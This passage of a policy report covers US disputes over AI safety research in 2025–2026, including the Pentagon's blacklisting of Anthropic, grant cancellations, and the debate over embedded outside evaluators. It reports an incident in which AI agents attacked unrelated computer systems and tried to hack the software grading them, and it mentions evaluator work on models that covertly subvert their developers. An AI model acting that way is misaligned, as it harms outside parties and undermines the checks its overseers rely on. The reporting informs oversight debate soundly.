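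NIST and the Commerce Department did not respond to Meyer before publication. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, defended the institute, saying that abolishing it would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive. The institute still existed in June, when Lutnick renamed it.

### Threats and penalties

In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who engage in political activities in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or other "principal" to register and disclose what they do. Cruz's reasons, given in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, were that GovAI had lobbied officials,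 commented on proposed policies, spoken at a Senate forum and joined the US institute's consortium, and that it was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute.

Disclosure laws serve a proper purpose, and registration would not have stopped GovAI from speaking. But Cruz's legal argument has a gap. He wrote that GovAI "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'" and should therefore register, whereas the passages he quotes require the agent to register. He could have argued that GovAI's American branch, which he called a "shell subsidiary", was the agent of its British parent. In the extracts his committee published, he shows that GovAI worked with the British government, but not that it took orders from it. GovAI called itself "a strictly independent organisation" and promised to cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's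 *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

This case counts as a threat, though a mild one. Cruz asked prosecutors to look at GovAI largely because it had taken part in public debate, not because of how it had spent a federal grant, and he held its interest in unemployment and inequality against it as "left-wing social policy". In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he also complains of efforts to spread standards that would let "unelected bureaucrats" oversee AI. That is a reasonable political objection, but it has no bearing on whether GovAI was a foreign agent. A foreign research group that reads the letter may decide that answering an American consultation is not worth the legal risk.

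In 2025 the State Department announced that it would deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. Governments have wide discretion over which foreigners to admit, and they may want to keep out someone who helped a foreign state silence Americans. But this policy penalised people for belonging to a lawful profession. It could affect a fact-checker who had never removed a post, or a moderator whose job was to delete images of child abuse. The policy was too broad even if one accepts only a weaker version of Masnick's defence of the profession. A federal judge temporarily blocked it in July 2026.

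The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of alleged retaliation for views on AI safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

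Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed:

- 26 March 2026: Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked one of the orders. According to CGTN (2026), she thought the order looked like illegal punishment for the company's opinions on AI safety.
- 8 April: three appeal judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) adds that they nevertheless expected the company to "suffer some irreparable harm" and promised to move quickly.
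- 19 May: two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).
- August: a federal judge ruled for Anthropic and blocked the blacklist, and Axios expected the government to appeal.

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as insisting after the August ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The Pentagon was not necessarily defying the judge, since the designation under the other law was still before the court in Washington.

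The government says it acted lawfully and for national security reasons. Its argument is reasonable up to a point. A general does not want to discover during a war that a supplier forbids a use he needs, and Anthropic's limits were terms of business as well as opinions. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from another company, which would have been ordinary priority-setting. The designation went further, because military contractors also could not use Claude in their Pentagon work after the April ruling, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic maintains that the designation is unlawful but says it still wants to work with the government.

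The case should be classed as retaliation because the penalty extended beyond the contract in dispute, although the Washington court may yet disagree. It also resembles *Vullo* more closely than anything the House staff reported about Biden's officials and AI companies does, because it involves a named official, a severe penalty and a company that had publicly refused to change its position.

### What is known about the effects

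Courts have restored some of the lost grants. On 23 June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate awards to University of California researchers whose grants it had ended by form letter. NSF restored 114 awards at 45 institutions. The order did not help researchers elsewhere who had received the same letter. NSF kept the original end dates, so teams that had lost two months had to ask for more time, and they got no extra money for the delay.

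NSF kept reviewing grants after Nextgov/FCW counted 430 cancellations in April, so dividing 114 by 430 would be misleading. Being on Cruz's list also did not mean that a project lost its funding. The list was about eight times as long as the April count, and neither the Democratic staff nor the reporters who rechecked the list established how many of its projects NSF later canceled.

Researchers may also lose funding without having a grant cancelled. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Science Committee accused NSF of secretly blocking new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale since 9 April. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Democratic Members Slam NSF for Covert Blacklisting of Universities* (2026) says the committee learned of this from a report in *Nature* seven weeks after that date. If the report is right, the block affected researchers because of where they work rather than what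 they study, which looks more like a penalty than a choice of priorities. NSF would have to give its reasons before anyone could be sure.

The figures for lost jobs are weaker, because the 500 dismissals at NIST were only a plan reported in the press. Measuring the effect on AI safety research would require knowing how many of the institute's staff left, how many of them had worked on testing models, and whether anyone replaced them. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, had announced her departure two weeks before the reports, so it cannot be counted as a result of the planned cuts.

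There is even less evidence about self-censorship. Shumpei Maruyama, a Japanese cell biologist with permanent residency in the United States, told Undark (2025) that just being on Cruz's list "is scary". The House Science Committee Democrats write that some researchers have received death threats and second-guess every word, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal. These accounts show that some people were afraid, but not how many changed their research or whether AI researchers were more affected than biologists.

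A survey could start to fill the gap in evidence by asking researchers which topics they had dropped, when, and why. It would also need to include researchers in fields that politicians had not targeted, because scientists drop projects for other reasons, such as boredom or better offers. Asking only about fear would be of little use, because frightened researchers may continue the same work.

Some researchers may continue the same work but describe it differently, for example by replacing "biased towards" with "favours". NSF tells applicants that "there is not a list of words" to avoid. But the Democratic staff say that every keyword NSF used in its review of existing grants also appears in Cruz's report, which gives applicants who know this a reason to choose different words.

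The Future of Privacy Forum's press release is the best-documented example of relabelling among these cases, but it concerns one organisation and a title. Cruz's staff mention an older example at NSF itself in their report. In 2013 Congress restricted NSF's spending on political science, and the agency cancelled that year's remaining grant requests in the field. In 2019 it replaced the political science programme with two new ones, called Accountable Institutions and Behavior, and Security and Preparedness. Cruz's staff say NSF "rebranded" the programme, though they also credit the new ones with clearer research aims.

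Relabelling makes the effects of pressure hard to measure. If 100 grant summaries mention "AI fairness" one year and only 40 do the next, a word count cannot show whether 60 projects ended or some continued under another name, such as "reliability testing". Finding out would require comparing the methods in the old and new proposals, which NSF does not normally publish in full.

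## The 2026 dispute over outside evaluators in AI companies

Until 2026, critics who alleged censorship mostly targeted work on fairness and misinformation. House staff complained that officials had pressed companies to "advance equity", and Trump condemned "woke AI". Research on catastrophic risk drew less criticism. Lutnick kept the American institute's tests for biological and cyber weapons when he renamed it, and Cruz's main complaint against GovAI in 2024 was foreign influence. The censorship charge spread to work on catastrophic risk in September 2026, after the head of Anthropic proposed letting outsiders monitor AI companies from the inside.

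### The proposals of September 2026

The proposal followed an alarming summer. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, named after OpenAI and a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the software that graded them. In early September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts received hundreds of millions of views, according to Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

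A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to slow down, starting with outside evaluators in every leading company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require them at other companies.

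An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has lasting access to a company's systems and staff, much as an employee does. Amodei compares the role to that of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training.

Previously, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before they sell it, during which time a badly trained model could tamper with its successor.

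On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it. They want every leading AI company to accept five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they publish, disclose conflicts of interest and take no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies may not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them.
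- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods and findings and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to remove sensitive information.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators can count on funding even then.
- Evaluators see the same systems and data as senior employees who do similar work.

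The signers come from both AI safety and AI ethics. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned about losing control of AI, signed alongside Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had recommended roughly this kind of cooperation.

### What evaluators would decide

Evaluators would choose their methods, reach their own conclusions and decide when to take a concern to the board. The Forum's five conditions give them no power to block a release, write a model's rules or decide what the model may say.

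Amodei's wider plan could give evaluators' conclusions more weight, because he wants evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. If Congress barred a company from training its next model until an evaluator had confirmed that the last one was under control, the evaluator would have something close to a veto. Such a law is plausible, since Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would include both embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

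The arrangements so far are more modest. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

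On 5 November METR published two reports based on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. One reviewed the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's August Risk Report (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Brookings had anticipated this sort of difficulty in the title of a September publication, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

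A company's right to veto a report does not necessarily make the report less open. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed another section of the same risk report in October. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but made no redactions. The researchers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them is Apollo Research, which describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with limited access, studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo may say publicly what it could not examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short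 of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

### Sacks's argument from analogy

Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI "czar" until March, first objected on economic grounds. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own and could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He rejected an antitrust exemption, which he said would let the companies form a cartel, and an approval process that would replace product liability. He also told CBS News that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic".

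In his post of 18 September, which links to the Forum's letter, Sacks recalls "media-generated panics" over Russia and Covid. He says social media companies responded by creating trust and safety teams, which worked with left-wing groups to silence conservatives and dissidents until Elon Musk bought Twitter. He predicts that "unfireable EA minders" (EA stands for effective altruism) will do the same inside AI companies, more thoroughly and less visibly. If they don't get their way, he expects them to tell the press that the company is endangering humanity.

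Three days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online named people and institutions. Its staff describe a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover the risks. The resulting fear, they say, strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power.

Both argue by analogy that because trust and safety teams ended up censoring people, embedded evaluators, which share certain features with them, will too. Even if the history is right, the conclusion follows only if those shared features are the ones that made censorship possible.

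### How far the likeness goes

The Foundation's main example of shared staff is Aviv Ovadya, a former fellow of the German Marshall Fund. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning Trump or restoring his account. They included a seven-day delay on his posts and a lesson with comprehension questions for readers who wanted to see content that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee advising on applications for ten grants of $100,000 each, for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. OpenAI's proposed questions for the experiments included how a chatbot should treat public figures and what content developers should restrict.

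This does connect moderating posts with deciding what chatbots say, but advising on grant applications is a different job from inspecting a company's training process. The Forum's letter is a better example of overlap for critics to cite, because researchers who study discrimination and researchers who study extinction risk both signed it. Their signatures show only that both groups want companies to give outsiders access.

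The Foundation also objects that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. That money could matter if officials used it to influence what METR asks of AI companies. But in September 2026 those officials worked for Trump, and it is hard to see why they would use METR to silence conservatives.

The ties to effective altruism are better documented. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds that many of the Forum's members belong to a network of organisations that grew with the movement's funding. He dismisses talk of extinction as "crank claims" but does not accuse anyone of censorship. The Foundation treats ideology itself as a warning sign and mentions that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. That view has little bearing on testing whether a model is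 sabotaging its successor, though it would be a good reason for concern if METR graded chatbots' answers about immigration. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the administration think its attacks on the movement distract from growing public concern about AI.

Sacks has a stronger point about accountability. Nobody elects evaluators, and a frightening report can hurt a company even if the report is wrong. The Forum's signers do want secure funding and protection from retaliation, and anyone with both would be fairly close to "unfireable".

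For now the companies have more power than the evaluators. Fortune headlined Nolan's report (2026) *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Publishing a critical report is also a form of speech. A company may feel pressure to respond to it, as a restaurant does after a bad review, but few people would call the review censorship.

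The comparison is weakest on power over what models say. Moderators could take down posts, but embedded evaluators cannot change a model's answers. Their current and proposed work also does not require them to judge claims about vaccines or elections. METR has been studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and Apollo is looking for covert disobedience. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (GovAI, 2026) recommends that evaluators start with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned.

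Critics could still prove right if the evaluators' job grows. The Forum's signers want evaluators to cover "a range of priority risk areas" and set no limit on the range. They cite a mental health evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, as an early use of the Forum's standard. Testing what a chatbot tells a suicidal teenager means judging its speech, though most people would want somebody to do that testing.

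"Alignment" could also be stretched to cover political opinions. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of unintended goals, which leaves little room for politics. A less careful evaluator might call a model misaligned because of what it says about affirmative action. A rule against grading lawful political opinions would reduce that risk without interfering with METR's or Apollo's current work. If the government required companies to have evaluators, and those evaluators pressured companies over such opinions, the law on jawboning could apply.

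### Conflicts of interest

A reader can doubt that the evaluators are independent without accepting anything Sacks wrote about censorship. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

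METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from these companies are well suited to evaluating models.

The reply addresses the crudest suspicion, that the companies pay METR to evaluate their work, but not the friendships between METR's staff and the companies' employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and by that standard METR would probably have to withdraw.

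Donations raise a separate problem. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the organization received nothing directly from AI companies in 2025, but that 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. If much of the donors' wealth is in Anthropic shares, a damning report on Anthropic could reduce their next donation. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control, and it deserves credit for publishing the percentages. Disclosure lets readers take the incentive into account but does not remove it.

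The Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, is meant to manage such conflicts. In a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that its donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister co-founded the company under review, who is offered a job there at four times the salary halfway through the review, and who knows that a harsh report could mean not being invited back.

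Sacks expects evaluators to bully the companies, while Gyges and Bak-Coleman expect them to be too lenient. The remedies also conflict, because an evaluator that a company cannot dismiss has less reason to flatter it but is closer to the "unfireable" minder that Sacks fears. METR's November review fits neither prediction well, since METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk and partly disagreed about the warning threshold, though this is only one case. Sacks made a better argument on 13 September, five days before his post about censorship, when he too questioned METR's independence.

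### Monopoly, secrecy and profit

Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the safety movement makes AI less safe. He says fear of superintelligence leads would-be regulators, including heads of AI companies, to favour leaving the technology to "an unaccountable monopoly". He argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself against misuse. He cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known safety researchers. In the happier one, the US government forces all AI laboratories to consolidate under presidential control.

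A scenario is not a policy proposal, and embedded evaluators should make companies more open than they are now. Petti's argument applies better to the rest of Amodei's plan. If the leading companies agree on how fast to develop AI, they compete less, and the rules may be written against newcomers that never joined the agreement. Anthropic's redactions also give some support to the worry about secrecy. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its motive could be safety or commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

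Legum, a progressive journalist, asks whether safety is a smokescreen. He calls Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is limiting its own work. He also quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI fear cheap competitors as they prepare to sell shares to the public. McNamee thinks they want the government to ban open-source rivals in the name of safety. His suspicion resembles Sacks's remark about a cartel, although the two men are on opposite sides politically.

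Embedded evaluators fit this theory poorly, because Anthropic took on the burden first and the step bans nobody's model. On 11 September Altman also dropped OpenAI's plan to go public in 2026, citing the concern about safety, which counts against the idea that the concern was meant to promote a share sale. McNamee's suspicion would look stronger if the companies lobbied for rules that only their open-source competitors would find hard to meet.

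### The administration's position, September to December

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. A White House official told Curi that the heads of AI companies "are not 12-year-olds" and could throttle their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. Some White House officials and some AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top companies.

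Two weeks later Trump brought AI executives to Washington for the ceremonial signing of a voluntary safety pact, which he described as "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Anthropic says the companies that signed the pact, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A photograph taken at the White House on 29 September shows Sacks among the executives, eleven days after he called such evaluators a new trust and safety layer.

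The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Under a voluntary pledge, a company can choose an accounting or consulting firm with no links to effective altruism, and Anthropic has taken on Accenture as well as METR. The administration evidently did not regard outside evaluation as censorship in itself. In the same month, it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the move.

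On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. This was a change of tone, though worrying about hackers and China is compatible with thinking that talk of extinction is a hoax. A week later, founders and investors in San Francisco were still delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, KQED reported.

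In the ten weeks to 19 November, Trump became more willing to admit that AI is dangerous, but he still opposed strong regulation. Reuters quoted him in November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On the 19th he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

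Amodei's push for legislation had made little progress by 1 December, when Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for his proposals. Without such a law, AI companies decide whether outside evaluators can work in them and for how long.

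## Which terms and priorities public programmes should use

Officials took "safety" out of programme names in 2025, but that may change. Democrats take over the majority in Congress in January 2027, and Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, as Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Anyone who writes such a law has to name the programme and decide which work it should fund. These are separate choices, though people often argue about the name when their disagreement is about the work.

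### A programme's name and its work

A government can change the terms a public programme uses without changing its priorities, and vice versa. The international network of safety institutes took a new name in December 2025 but carried on with much the same work. Under Biden, the US AI Safety Institute kept its name while social questions lost their place in its plans. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, which studies technology's effects on society, went to the November 2023 workshop where NIST began planning the institute. NIST had proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls asking NIST to have all the groups consider discrimination, because it affects evaluation, red-teaming and AI-generated content. NIST did not do this, and it turned the Society and Technology group into one on "Safety & Security".

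Outsiders also learn little from the names. The headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the American office a "center for AI safety", while Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) calls it a "Federal AI security center". According to the Cato Institute, the draft federal AI bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have the office license outside organisations to audit how the largest developers guard against catastrophic risks. At the time of the draft, the office's official name contained neither "safety" nor "security".

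Another Obernolte bill, which the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026, would write the office into law, Roll Call reported. A list of duties in a statute protects a line of research better than a name does. Lutnick renamed the institute with a press statement, but a commerce secretary would need Congress to change the law before dropping a legal duty.

### Broad safety, national security and existential safety

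Harding and Kirk-Giannini want "AI safety" to cover every harm from AI. For a public programme, their best argument is that the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts and take part in political discussions. For example, a minister who asks for advice on AI safety in the narrow sense may never meet anyone who studies hiring software.

A definition as broad as "prevents harm from AI" gives the programme's managers little help in choosing projects. If they can fund ten projects and receive a hundred applications, it will rule out hardly any of them. It also brings research on misinformation into the programme, which draws the programme into the argument about censorship.

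Lutnick prefers a programme for "demonstrable" risks to national security, and Kyle's version in Britain is similar but looser. This focus is attractive because few people in either party regard instructions for a nerve agent as a political opinion. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, notices a tension in Lutnick's announcement, which promises national security standards that will not limit innovators. A centre working on those terms can find a danger but can only advise the developer to address it.

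Requiring a risk to be "demonstrable" is unsafe, because the demonstration may be an accident. Until the summer of 2026, an official could have said that nobody had shown that AI agents would break out of a test and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents then did so in the Hugging Face incident, and a programme that had waited for proof would have started its research after the attack.

The condition also doesn't explain why Lutnick left out discrimination. Oduro counts bias and discrimination among AI's most documented harms, and an auditor can demonstrate a gap in selection rates with simple arithmetic. Discrimination falls outside the programme because it does not threaten national security, however good the evidence.

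Some researchers who fear human extinction prefer a separate term for their work. Krueger and Andrew Critch wrote a paper on "human existential safety", and Critch discusses the need for more precise concepts in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. With a separate term, students and donors can see which problem they would be working on or funding. It also protects the budget for that work, since a laboratory that works on self-driving cars cannot easily describe its work as existential safety.

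The priority behind the term needs a separate defence. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial about "AI doomsday", argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. That is a strong reason to fund some research, but the calculation does not show whether the chance is anywhere near one in a thousand.

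New labels also lose their intended meaning. *A note on terminology*, from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that "AI existential safety" is easily shortened to "AI safety", which in practice often means self-driving cars. In *Alignment and safety part one*, Krueger mentions a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff" and might have said the opposite five years earlier.

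A government would have a more serious problem with the term, because it would have to decide how severe a harm must be to count. An engineered virus that killed ten million people would not end humanity, but no health minister would want the testers to ignore it.

### Andrew Ng's case for "responsible AI"

In the week of Vance's Paris speech, the computer scientist Andrew Ng welcomed it and proposed saying "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety". Ng's *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) begins by comparing an aeroplane with a laptop. A badly built aeroplane may well crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot, so it makes sense to call the aeroplane itself unsafe. People can use a laptop well or badly, and nobody campaigns for "laptop safety".

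Ng argues that AI, like a laptop, is a general-purpose technology whose effects depend on how people use it. Ng therefore thinks governments and companies should eliminate harmful applications rather than try to make the underlying technology safe. Ng's examples include sexual deepfakes of real people, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnosis and addictive products. In Ng's view, the 2023 summit at Bletchley slowed European AI with science-fiction fears and made nobody safer.

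The argument works well for hiring software. A language model may be harmless when it drafts a job advertisement but discriminate when it ranks the applicants, so an auditor would learn little from testing the model alone. Labour regulators also know more about hiring than AI specialists do.

The laptop comparison works badly for agents. No user asked the agents in the Hugging Face incident to attack other people's computers, so a bad choice of application does not explain the harm. The agents were more like an aeroplane that fails despite having a good pilot, and Ng accepts that aeroplanes need safety work. The laptop was a better comparison in February 2025, when most people used AI to answer questions.

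Instructions for making a pathogen fall somewhere in between. The harm depends on the user, but governments sometimes act before anyone misuses a dangerous product. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that can also be used in bombs, and many countries restrict its sale because the police cannot watch every buyer. Testing whether a model gives dangerous help to anyone who asks rests on the same reasoning.

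Ng's term, "responsible AI", has so far failed as a way out of the political dispute. His list of harms includes misinformation, the word conservative critics distrust most. A few weeks after Ng's letter, NIST removed both "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from its consortium's list of skills.

### Discrimination, measurement and speech

Oduro's experience at NIST is the best argument for an explicit duty to study discrimination. If a programme treats discrimination as everybody's concern, nobody in particular loses when it is dropped. But naming it also makes it an easy target, as happened with "AI fairness" on the consortium's list.

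Left and right may have more common ground here than the politicians suggest. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how American outlets cover AI risks. Discrimination and toxic output featured in 36.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, while outlets nearer the centre covered the subject less than either. The right-leaning outlets may well have been writing about "woke" chatbots rather than hiring tools. Congress could still word the duty to cover unjustified differences in treatment by race or sex, whichever group loses. That wording would cover both the hiring tool that marks women down and the image generator that refused to celebrate white people's achievements.

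The international network chose the word "measurement", and others use similar language. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either produce the evidence for their safety claims themselves or choose the vendor that does. People who disagree about the risks can still agree that a test should give the same result when repeated. But neutral wording also makes it easy to drop a subject quietly, because a programme that has promised only "measurement" breaks no promise if it stops measuring discrimination.

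The Cato Institute cares more about keeping the government out of what models say than about what a programme studies. It worries that the Obernolte and Trahan draft could lead to "collateral censorship", in which a company removes lawful output to avoid trouble. Under the draft, a developer could pay up to $1 million per violation per day for knowingly false statements about its risk management, and auditors would have reasons to be strict. Cato would still let standards restrict content linked to a limited list of catastrophic harms. Some official would have to write that list, so the government would keep a small role in deciding what models should not say.

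### Five projects under each programme

The examples here are five projects that a government might fund: an audit of a hiring tool, a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens, a standard for labelling synthetic video, a paired-prompt test of political slant, and a study of why AI agents leave their test environments. Where nobody has said how a position applies to a project, the entry is an inference from its stated purpose.

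| Programme | Hiring audit | Pathogen test | Video labels | Political slant test | Study of escaping agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad "safety" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the slant does harm | Yes |
| National security | No | Yes | Only for hostile states' fakes | Only for adversaries' models | Probably |
| Responsible AI | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Existential safety | No | Only for the worst pathogens | No | No | Yes |
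| Duty on discrimination | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Measurement | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| No government role in speech | Allowed | Allowed | No | Only for models it buys | Allowed |

Cato's position limits what a government may do, so the entry "allowed" means only that Cato does not object. Escaping agents are marked "probably" under the security programme because the Hugging Face attack was a cyber attack, although Lutnick's list includes malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. The duty on discrimination does not cover political slant because party membership is not usually a protected characteristic.

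None of these programmes would clearly be responsible for testing chatbots for political slant, even though much of the dispute is about slant. A broad safety programme would first have to show that a slanted answer harms someone. A measurement programme could run the test but would not have to. The federal government now deals with slant mainly through its purchasing rules. Universities may be the best place to run the test, because officials who graded chatbots' politics would sometimes be grading criticism of their own government.

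Each of the other four projects clearly falls under at least one programme, but whether it is covered depends on which programme the government picks. A national security programme alone, which is close to the current American arrangement, would leave out the hiring audit and only partly cover the labels. Adding a duty on discrimination would cover the audit. Pairing "responsible AI" with existential safety would cover the audit, the labels and the agents, but not pathogens that are deadly without threatening everyone.

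Ethics and safety researchers could also each leave video labels to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work on deepfakes in both ethics and safety papers, whereas research on biased decisions is mostly in the ethics papers and research on weapons mostly in the safety papers. They warn that when fields divide the work too neatly, neither may take up a problem that falls between them.

### Whether wording changes public support

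We found no published experiment that describes the same programme to everyone and varies only its name, calling it an "AI safety" programme for some people and an "AI security" or "responsible AI" programme for others. The nearest evidence comes from polls whose questions differ in content as well as wording.

The closest is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute, a research group that polls on advanced AI, asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%. Three of the questions asked about single proposals:

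| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| National-security testing by the government | 59% | 56% | 65% |

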